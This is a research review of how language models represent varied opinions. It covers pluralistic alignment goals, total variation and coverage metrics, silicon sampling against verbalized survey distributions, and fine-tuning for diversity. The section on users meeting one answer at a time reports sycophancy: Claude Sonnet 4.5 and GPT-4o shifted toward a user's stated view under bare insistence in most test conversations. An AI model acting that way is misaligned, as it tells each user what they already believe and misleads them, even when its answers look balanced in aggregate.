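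Without a checker, an even mix of methods does worse than the ordinary attempts. A vote among the ordinary attempts almost always picks method A's answer and is right on 80% of the problems. With an even mix, the vote is equally likely to pick either method's answer and is right on 50%.

Nitarach's results from a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems fit the case without a checker. The system chose each answer by a vote over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, and solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then prompted some of the attempts to use other strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Three such mixtures scored 38, 40 and 40, within the normal variation between runs. Used alone, the other strategies mostly scored between 36 and 39, so any gain from variety had to make up for weaker attempts.

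Nitarach also argues that prompts could not help because the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated. The calculation does not support this, because its formula gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both right and wrong answers. A better-supported explanation is that voting discards some correct answers. The best vote solved 42 problems, while 20 attempts by the same model included at least one right answer on about 45.5. Part of that difference comes from the larger number of attempts, but a checker that can recognise a correct answer when most attempts are wrong could recover the rest.

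## What pluralistic alignment asks of a set of answers

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not the answer to "Should the city expand car-free streets?", because people disagree about what the city should aim for. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to build models that represent such disagreement instead of settling on one preferred answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals, which call for different ways of generating answers.

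### Three goals

The definitions start from what counts as a reasonable answer. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. All the reasonable answers to a question form its Overton window, a term from political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The goals are:

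- Overton pluralism: the model presents every answer in the window, either as a set or in one response that combines them.
- Steerable pluralism: when the prompt specifies a perspective, such as a group, a school of thought or a value, the response faithfully reflects it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give each answer as a specified population is.

Overton pluralism suits joint generation because a list or a single long answer can name every view. Separate calls cover all the views only if the model gives each one often enough for it to appear in the sample.

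Distributional pluralism is a property of many separate calls because it is defined in terms of p(y | x), the distribution from which each call draws. The distribution a model verbalizes may not match p(y | x), and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating sampled answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable.

Steerable pluralism depends mainly on what the prompt specifies. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B predict the most common survey answer in a given country. Accuracy was about 71% when the prompt included examples of the country's answers, roughly eight percentage points higher than when it only named the country. Because only the most common answer counts as correct, even a perfect score would not show that the model represents disagreement within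 the country.

A prompt can also change a model's answers without making them more faithful. Wu and Bodhwani measure the gain from steering as

gain = D(unsteered model, group) − D(steered model, group)

where D is a distance such as total variation. Suppose a group splits 40/40/20 and the model gives the first answer every time by default. If naming the group makes the model give the second answer every time, the distance stays at 0.60. The gain is 0, although every answer has changed.

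Post-training may make each answer more comprehensive while moving the distribution of separate answers away from the population's. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity on open-ended questions to the removal of unhelpful text and to longer answers, each of which covers several of the base model's samples. On international survey questions, Sorensen and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 for the base model to 0.53 after post-training. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and US respondents was 0.26.

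### An example with a 60/30/10 split

Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 10% want to keep the current rules. The table shows how far several outputs are from these percentages if a reader takes each output as a statement of how common the views are.

| Output | Shares | Views covered | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
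| Separate calls that always give the majority view | 100/0/0 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 |
| Separate calls that never give the rarest view | 60/40/0 | 2 of 3 | 0.10 |
| List that names each view once | 33/33/33 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 |
| The same list plus a view nobody holds | 25/25/25, and 25 for the extra view | 3 of 3 | 0.40 |
| Stated distribution | 60/30/10 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The list does better than the collapsed model on both measures. Calls that split 60/40/0 are closer to the population than the list is, but they leave out a view that one resident in ten holds. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that researchers should report missing answers alongside any distance. They also pair coverage with validity, the share of generated views that people in the reference population support. The list with the invented view has full coverage but a validity of 3/4.

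Separate calls are an inefficient way to show all the views, even if the distribution of answers matches the population perfectly. Five calls include all three views only 31% of the time, and it takes 29 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest one.

A list that gives each view equal space can make the views seem equally supported, which is called false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this. If the stated shares are accurate, the list covers the range of reasonable views and shows how common each one is in the population.

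### Whose views form the reference

The residents of one city are an easy reference population, but it is much less clear whom a general assistant should represent. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate question from the choice of goal. They surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026, and found 29 that specified both a goal and a reference group of real people. Some works pursued several combinations, which gives 38 entries:

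| Goal | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The first column includes studies that sample a single country, because the second column is only for works that compare countries or have the model represent a particular country. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that measures Overton coverage separately for different countries or subgroups.

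The choice of reference matters because a model can match the whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. Suppose two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The overall split is 50/50 for both the people and the model, so the distance between them is 0, but within each group it is 0.6. A model also has only one output distribution for a given prompt, so it cannot match two groups that disagree unless the prompt names the group. In that case, distributional pluralism also requires steerability.

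Describing different people in the prompt can also make a set of answers more diverse. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), models wrote book reviews using either persona prompts or temperature-based sampling. With personas, the reviews better covered the topics that human reviewers raise, and in more realistic proportions. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics this way. All models covered a considerably smaller share of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics, so a set of reviews can mention the same topics as human reviewers without expressing their full range of opinions.

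### How many views one answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured Overton coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 participants who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. Each participant answered three questions. For each question, they:

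1. wrote a short statement of their own view
2. rated answers from eight models, from 1 to 5, on how well the answer represented that view
3. voted on at least ten other participants' statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that viewpoint's group gives the answer an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that a model's answer covers, averaged over the questions.

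Adjusted for differences between questions, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Pooling the answers of all eight models, so that a viewpoint counts as covered if any model's answer covers it, raises the score to 0.69 but still leaves out almost a third of the viewpoints.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters. Participants held six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them. Over all questions, covering only the largest group on each would give a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53.

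These scores come from small groups. Each question had about 60 participants, who formed an average of seven groups on value questions and nearly ten on political ones. A typical group had six to nine members, and the group with a mixed position on gun control had about three. A few unusual ratings can change whether such a group counts as covered. This noise probably inflates the pooled score, because that score uses the best of eight averages. The scores also cover only models from spring 2025 or earlier.

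To avoid running a new survey for every model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But they replaced only one model's ratings at a time, so most of each ranking still came from people. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh by human ratings but first by predicted ones. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about automated coverage scores, since the models it tested tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text.

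### Should answers follow the population?

A distributionally pluralistic model repeats its population's factual mistakes. If 10% of people believe a false claim, the model asserts it in 10% of its calls. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population also reproduces harmful opinions if they are common, and suggest allowing only reasonable answers. The distance from the population then equals the share of people whose views are excluded. For example, dropping the 10% view from the 60/30/10 split and rescaling gives 67/33/0, which is a distance of 0.10 from the original split.

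A stated distribution avoids this conflict because a model can report that 10% of people believe a claim without asserting it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A survey researcher needs false beliefs in the data, but someone asking for medical advice doesn't want them in the answer.

Some factual questions also have several defensible answers, depending on whose sources one accepts. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute. A rule that applies pluralism only to questions of opinion would miss them.

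On moral and political questions, a view's popularity does not show that it is right or that repeating it is neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) therefore judges answers by the approval of different groups. Only counting the views an answer covers does not account for the fact that adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval, or that a longer answer can be less desirable because it is harder to read.

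### Who decides which views are reasonable?

The definition of the Overton window leaves open how many people make up a "significant swath". In the 60/30/10 example, if a view needs at least 5% support to count, the window includes all three views and the collapsed model covers a third of it. Raising the minimum to 20% increases the model's coverage to half, and raising it to 40% increases coverage to the whole window, although the model's answers have not changed.

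If people supply the views, someone still has to choose which people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. A reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present, not how common it is, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues replied that they follow the established convention for Overton pluralism, would present the results as specific to Reddit, and could apply the method to other sources. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed and who validated each view, and any disagreement about what is reasonable.

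Developers who never define a window still make a choice, because preference tuning has its own way of settling disagreements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model, given unlimited data and full flexibility, ranks answers by their Borda score. This is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose annotators rank three answers as follows:

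| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

Answer A beats each alternative with 60% of annotators, so its score is 0.60. Answer B beats A with 40% and C with 90%, so its score is the average, 0.65. The reward model therefore ranks B highest, although 60% of annotators like A best. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that scoring answers by their average win rate favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others reject.

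### Users meet one answer at a time

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three goals apply to a set of answers, while a person in a conversation gets one answer, which depends on what they have already said. Suppose every resident in the 60/30/10 example tells a model their view, and the model agrees each time. Across all conversations, the answers exactly match the distribution of views in the population, but each resident hears only their own view.

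Researchers tested how models handle disagreement by writing 198 two-turn conversations on topics such as health, finance and work. In each, the user makes a value claim and then insists on it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Annotators judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's had a good reason, such as a new argument.

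The figures for unprincipled changes may be too high. Annotators coded ambiguous cases as giving in to pressure, so the reported rates (49% and 62% of changed positions) are more like upper bounds, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call them lower bounds. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was also broadly correct, so moving towards it could improve the answer. The researchers acknowledge that judging a reason as "principled" requires a standard, and that people from different traditions may disagree about it.

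They also accept that testing coverage still requires measures over sets. The objection is weak when the user is a researcher who collects the whole set, as in a simulated survey. In a chat, a single answer that presents several views would partly address the objection, but Mundada and colleagues found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. A coverage score from neutral prompts may therefore overstate how many views a user will see after stating an opinion.

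## Opinion surveys: simulated respondents or a described distribution

Researchers who want to estimate how a population would answer a survey question can use a language model in two ways. In silicon sampling, each prompt describes one person by attributes such as age, sex, race, education, income and party, the model answers as that person, and the researchers pool the answers. Alternatively, the researchers can ask the model in a single call, without personas, what share of the population would give each answer. Silicon sampling is a version of independent sampling in which the persona changes from call to call. The single call returns a verbalized distribution, which is a form of joint generation.

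### Differences between people and randomness in one persona

If zᵢ is the description of person i, pooling the answers of N personas estimates the average

q(y) = (1/N) × Σ p(y | x, zᵢ)

The pooled answers can vary because different personas favour different answers, and because the same persona answers differently in different calls. A real person who answers a question twice will often give the same answer, but a persona with six attributes fits thousands of people, and they don't all agree. For the pooled result to be right, repeated calls for that persona have to vary as much as those people do, unless the prompt adds details that tell them apart.

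Suppose a population has three equally large groups, in which 80%, 70% and 60% agree with a statement, so that 70% agree overall. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, the pooled survey shows 100% agreement, which is a total variation distance of 0.30 from the real distribution. The variance of the real answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.203 lies within the groups and only 0.007 between them, so a model that gives one fixed answer per group misses nearly all of it.

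### Single draws from a stated target

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, by Jang, Kim and Lee, begins with tests that require no knowledge of public opinion. Each prompt stated a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked GPT-4o to draw from it. Across five target distributions, with 200 calls for each, the average total variation distance between single draws and the target was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, such as telling the model about its bias or showing it 20 example draws, reduced this to 0.43 at best. When the model instead wrote a list of 20 draws or stated the probabilities, the average distance was 0.03.

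The single draws did depend on the stated target. When the target share for A was 70%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, and when the researchers swapped the shares, it answered B in all 200. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to write a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, and the answer was always A.

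The error was as low as 0.03 partly because the target was in the prompt, so the model could copy "70%" and "30%". Across ten lists for the same target, the 20 items came in almost the same order every time, which suggests that the model composed a fixed sequence with the right counts instead of drawing items at random. The tests show that single draws fail even when the model has all the information it needs, but they can't show whether it can describe a population whose opinions are not in the prompt.

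Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same difficulty. Their average distances from the targets ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 for single draws, while all their lists were within 0.05 of the targets.

Post-training makes single draws worse. In OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained on trillions more tokens, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model (0.203), while the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.540.

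In these comparisons, the base models saw worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models did not, which could account for part of the gap. Jang, Kim and Lee avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the prompt fixed and adding different amounts of the fine-tuning update to OLMo-2's base weights. The distance grew from 0.236 with none of the update to 0.317 with all of it, and to 0.410 with 125% of it.

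### Pooled personas and a single description

To compare model outputs with real opinions, the same researchers used 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of US surveys by the Pew Research Center. The table shows GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results.

| Method | Calls per question | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 personas, fixed prompt | 100 | 0.46 |
| 100 personas drawn from the question's real respondents | 100 | 0.48 |
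| 100 personas, varied prompts | 100 | 0.36 |
| Verbalized distribution, no personas | 1 | 0.22 |

A single description had less than half the error of 100 pooled personas. But GPT-4o's separate answers still don't follow the distribution it describes, so it is not distributionally pluralistic.

Each persona usually gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. For 20 of the questions, the researchers repeated the call 50 times for each of five personas. In 57 of these 100 persona–question pairs, all 50 answers were identical, and in 80 pairs one answer made up more than 90%. This consistency would not be a flaw if each persona represented a single person. The evidence of failure is the distance of 0.46, which shows that the differences between personas did not reproduce the differences between people.

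To test whether the 100 personas had the wrong mix of attributes, the researchers drew new personas for each question from the people who had answered it, using the survey's weights. The distance was 0.484 with the new personas and 0.459 with the original ones, a difference compatible with chance. This rules out a wrong mix of groups as the explanation for the distance. But the new personas also had only six attributes, so the descriptions may still have been too thin to separate people within a group.

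Varying the prompt reduced the error by 21% at no extra cost. For each call, the software randomly chose the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the spaces, punctuation and opening words produced 13% of this reduction, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15% of it. The added variation was more than noise, because the gap between Democratic and Republican personas was in the right direction on 76% of the questions tested with varied prompts, up from 64%.

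But this variation doesn't come from differences between people. A persona whose opinion changes with the order of the options may improve the aggregate result while being less believable as an individual.

In a few cases, varied personas came slightly closer to the survey results than a description did. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B (a distance of 0.276 versus 0.293) and, on questions with three options, with Qwen3-8B (0.170 versus 0.196). The Qwen3-8B result is based on only eight questions. On questions with two options, varying the prompt moved Qwen2.5-7B further from the survey results, from 0.150 to 0.222.

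### Describing particular groups

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models estimate the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. The data came from OpinionQA, international surveys and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books.

They compared a verbalized distribution with a list of 30 answers and with the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options in a single call. Separate calls sample from these probabilities. The table gives total variation distances averaged over the three datasets.

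| Model | Option probabilities | List of 30 answers | Verbalized distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus | not measured | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | not measured | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, so separate calls would be further from people's answers than an estimate that uses no information about them. Adjusting the temperature brought the score for GPT-4's option probabilities down to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

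The lists had 9% to 44% higher error than the verbalized distributions. The lists' length could explain some of this, since 30 random draws from the correct distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. But a list need not be random, and 30 well-chosen answers can match any split over four options to within about 0.03. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, a 2025 comparison of models with international surveys, cites these results as its reason for using verbalized distributions.

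Even the best descriptions were rough. On the US opinion and book questions, GPT-4's verbalized distributions had an average distance of 0.204 from the actual answers, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how a group had answered. The models were only a little more accurate than people's guesses about others, which Meister and colleagues consider a highly questionable basis for survey results.

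### Stable descriptions that disagree

Verbalized distributions can look convincing when there is nothing to check them against. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 US airports to choose from. At a temperature of 0.2, the model chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate calls. At a temperature of 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, Chicago's other airport, 3%.

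Verbalized distributions from the same model included 34 or 35 destinations. The study attributes the 35 to a single call, but the notes to its results refer to 20 calls, and one call for Indianapolis in the main experiment gave 19 destinations. The difference from separate calls is large either way.

Listing more destinations does not make a distribution more accurate, and the study has no data on travellers' real choices. Across 20 traveller profiles, Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters gave the same top destination only 30% of the time, although repeated calls to one model mostly gave the same leading destinations. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if each gives consistent answers.

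### Accurate guesses make a population too uniform

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks from behavioural science, including economic games and a personality questionnaire. For nine of the tasks, it pooled a model's predictions for individual people and compared the result with the human distribution. No task asked a model to describe the distribution itself, so the benchmark tests only simulated respondents.

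The predictions varied less than the human responses. Among the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions ranged from 0.53 times the human value for Claude Opus 5 to 0.70 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Centaur-70B, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, it was 0.93 times the human value. Centaur-70B ranked second of the 20 models for distributions but 18th for individual predictions.

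A narrow spread can result from maximizing accuracy as well as from mode collapse. Suppose people who fit the same description split 40/30/30 over three answers. A model that always guesses the first answer is right 40% of the time, but its answers don't vary. A model that draws answers in the correct proportions matches the group's split but is right only 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. Guessing individual answers correctly and matching the group's split conflict whenever the description doesn't determine the answer, which helps explain why the rankings differ.

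A person's description usually doesn't determine their answers. Given only demographics, the best model in *BehaviorBench* correctly predicted 32.4% of answers on a five-point personality questionnaire. The models' predicted distributions were also inaccurate. On average, the closest one for each task was 4.6 times as far from the human distribution as sampling error alone would produce.

### Links between one person's answers

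Some simulations need individual respondents, which a verbalized distribution does not contain. In Zhang and colleagues' donation conversations, for example, each simulated person had to reply to a persuader. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write the distribution and then using an external random number generator to draw answers from it.

Drawing each answer independently from a described distribution reproduces the described mix of answers to one question, but across several questions it loses the correlations between a person's answers. Suppose half of a population favours both of two policies and the other half opposes both. Each policy has 50% support, but independent draws would make half of the simulated people favour exactly one policy, which nobody in the population does. A model could write out the joint distribution for two five-point questions, which has 25 entries,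 but the distribution for ten such questions has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure how well a simulated population covers whole respondents. They used 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Within each demographic group, they found the distance from every real person to the most similar simulated one. Their score takes the 95th percentile of these distances and divides it by the same figure for real people:

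gap = d₉₅(people to simulated respondents) / d₉₅(people to other people)

A gap of 1 means the simulated respondents cover people as well as another human sample would. The table also includes a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between pairs of questions.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
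|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from the human distribution for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with corrected totals for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The independent draws show roughly what separate verbalized distributions could achieve if they were perfectly accurate. They covered people better than any of the six models did, even though the models' prompts included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. But once the researchers corrected the models' totals for each question, the models did better than the independent draws. The models' respondents therefore contain some information about which answers go together, which question-by-question descriptions lack. The copula captures more of this information, but it has an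 advantage because its parameters come from the same people it has to cover.

Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of a shorter history, shrank the gap for every model on both surveys. In two of these 12 combinations of model and survey, the gap fell significantly below the gap for independent draws, but the copula's gap was still smaller.

A model can also fill in a person's whole questionnaire in one call, which is joint generation for a single respondent. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared this with a series of separate, small requests. They had GPT-5.4 simulate each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times, on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The single call took 3 seconds instead of 20, cost half as much and was at least as faithful to the real answers. But both methods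 understated how much opinions vary and distorted how they relate to one another. Most studies still use separate requests. Of the 75 preprints on silicon sampling that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used them, 17 used large combined requests, and eight of these used both.

### Subgroups and published results

A description of the whole population doesn't show how its groups differ. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods by having 30 simulated people from a group each write a distribution, then averaging the distributions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate the distributions and compared the averages with the real answers of demographic groups in five survey datasets.

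Telling the model only the attribute that defined the group, such as "You are Male", gave average distances between 0.13 and 0.32. Some of this accuracy has little to do with the group. On the General Social Survey, for example, the distance was 0.151 with the attribute and 0.169 with no information about the group. On another survey, adding the attribute made the estimates slightly worse.

Detailed personas based on film reviews or shopping histories rarely did better than the single attribute. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to a mismatch between the people behind the personas and the survey's respondents. Assigning the personas to the correct demographic groups improved the results substantially.

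Group labels can also produce stereotypes. Meister and colleagues had models simulate Democrats on the question of whether they would read a particular book. The models' average share for "very unlikely" was 13%, compared with 33% among real Democrats. Adding the real results for five similar questions to the prompt greatly reduced the error.

Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) covers 30 countries and 42 survey questions. It concludes that silicon sampling can support exploratory rankings of countries but not claims about individuals or distributions.

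Verbalized distributions may be accurate partly because the model recalls published results. OpinionQA and the Pew results in it were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Asking for the population's distribution could lead the model to reproduce a published table, while asking it to answer as a 45-year-old woman is less likely to do so. Any advantage from recall would disappear for a new question.

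Some indirect evidence suggests that recall isn't the whole explanation. On the 25 OpinionQA questions that GPT-4o described worst, where recall presumably helped least, Jang, Kim and Lee found that description still had a smaller error than pooled personas (0.34 versus 0.49). Meister and colleagues collected their book ratings themselves, so these offer another check. Naming the group improved the estimates less for books than for OpinionQA. That would fit a role for recall, but a person's party also predicts their taste in books less well than it predicts their politics, which could also explain the difference.

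A direct test would compare both methods on surveys conducted after the model's training ended. For a population that nobody has surveyed, researchers can't know how accurate a description is until they ask real people at least some of the questions.

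## Training models to give varied answers

Researchers can use survey answers from real people to train a model as well as to check it. Training can change p(y | x), the distribution that each separate call samples from, or make the model better at writing a varied set of answers in one context.

These aims differ even under the same reward. Suppose a question has two good answers, A and B, and a pair of answers earns a reward of 1 if it contains both. A model that writes the pair as a list can earn the full reward by writing A and then B every time. When asked for a single answer, it could still always give A. If the pair comes from two separate calls, and the model gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the pair contains both answers with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, so the model earns the most reward on average by giving each answer half the time.

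### Why fine-tuning can err in either direction

Supervised fine-tuning removed much of Olmo 3's diversity, but Skobelev and colleagues show that it has no built-in tendency to do so. They compare C(q) and C(p), the two chances of a match behind the collision ratio. Imagine fitting a model many times, each time to a new random sample of the population's answers. If b is the difference between the average fitted distribution and p, then

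average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)

The variance, summed over all answers, and the squared bias are never negative, so they push towards mode collapse. The last term is positive if the fitted models give the population's common answers too much probability, and negative if they give them too little. The table shows the terms for a population that splits 70/30 and two equally likely fits.

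| The two possible fits | Variance | Squared bias | Last term | Average C(q) − C(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 or 70/30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| 80/20 or 60/40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 70/30 or 50/50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

In the middle row, the fits are right on average but still slightly too repetitive. The formula holds for any training method, so it can't be used to predict which term will dominate. To measure the terms, Skobelev and colleagues fitted 10,000 small models to each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, the models started from random weights and were too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sample sizes. In the other, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens and were too repetitive, mainly because of variance and squared bias.

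The size of the error has a limit:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p, q)

The chance of a match is the average, over pairs of independent answers, of a number that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The population's average and the model's can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Because the answers in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the bound is the square root of the single-answer divergence. For the 95/5 model and the 70/30 population, the bound is √0.32 ≈ 0.57, and the actual difference is 0.325.

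Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so enough data from the population should also correct the variety of the model's answers. But the divergence for a long answer is the sum over its tokens. For a 400-token answer, the bound is informative only if the average divergence per token is below 0.0025, so it is of little use for whole programs or stories. The bound also doesn't imply that more preference data will help, because extra comparisons bring the model closer to a distribution reshaped by the rewards, not to the population's.

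### Tests on surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They adjusted fewer than 1% of the parameters. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same models on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. The table shows median collision ratios, where 1 is the human level and higher values mean less variety than humans show.

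| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | CodeNet, before | CodeNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

On the surveys, about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, were enough to keep every median within 10% of the human level. Smaller datasets could make results worse. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, started at 0.99 on the General Social Survey and rose as high as 2.22 before it recovered.

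The proportions of the answers also moved closer to those among people. Training on all the data, between 1.5 and 4.7 million examples per survey, reduced the median total variation distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, but this comparison includes people whose answers were in the training data. For people whose answers were used for neither training nor validation, the distance fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Part of the remaining distance is noise, since some of these comparisons use only five people.

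The more serious limitation is that the researchers held out people but tested the model on the same questions it was trained on. The experiment shows that a model can learn a population's split on a question from enough answers to that question, but anyone who has those answers can count them. A model would be more useful for questions that nobody has asked yet. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its results more realistic on other surveys. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a much smaller test.

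On CodeNet, each model wrote 32 programs per problem. The researchers measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models' programs varied more than the human solutions, which suggests that mode collapse is not universal. But the human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so mistakes may account for some of the extra variety. Only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs parsed at that stage.

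### Even distributions and unfamiliar tasks

An older method needs far fewer answers. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, trained models on many acceptable answers to the same prompt, each weighted by its desired probability p*(y):

loss = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y | x)

The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the target distribution p*. For random numbers from 1 to 10, the target gave each number an equal probability. Training raised the entropy of Llama 2 13B's answers from 1.07 to 2.29, and a perfectly even spread has an entropy of 2.30. For first names, training used a sample of 200 names from US birth records. A thousand calls to Llama 2 returned 129 different names before training and 490 after, and most of the outputs were not among the training names. A thousand random draws from the birth records contained 714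 different names.

The effect also carried over to tasks the models were not trained on. The team trained models on five kinds of task, such as names, dates and numbers, and tested them on a sixth. Entropy rose on the sixth task for all three models, but when that task was fruits or African countries, it rose considerably more if the training data included it.

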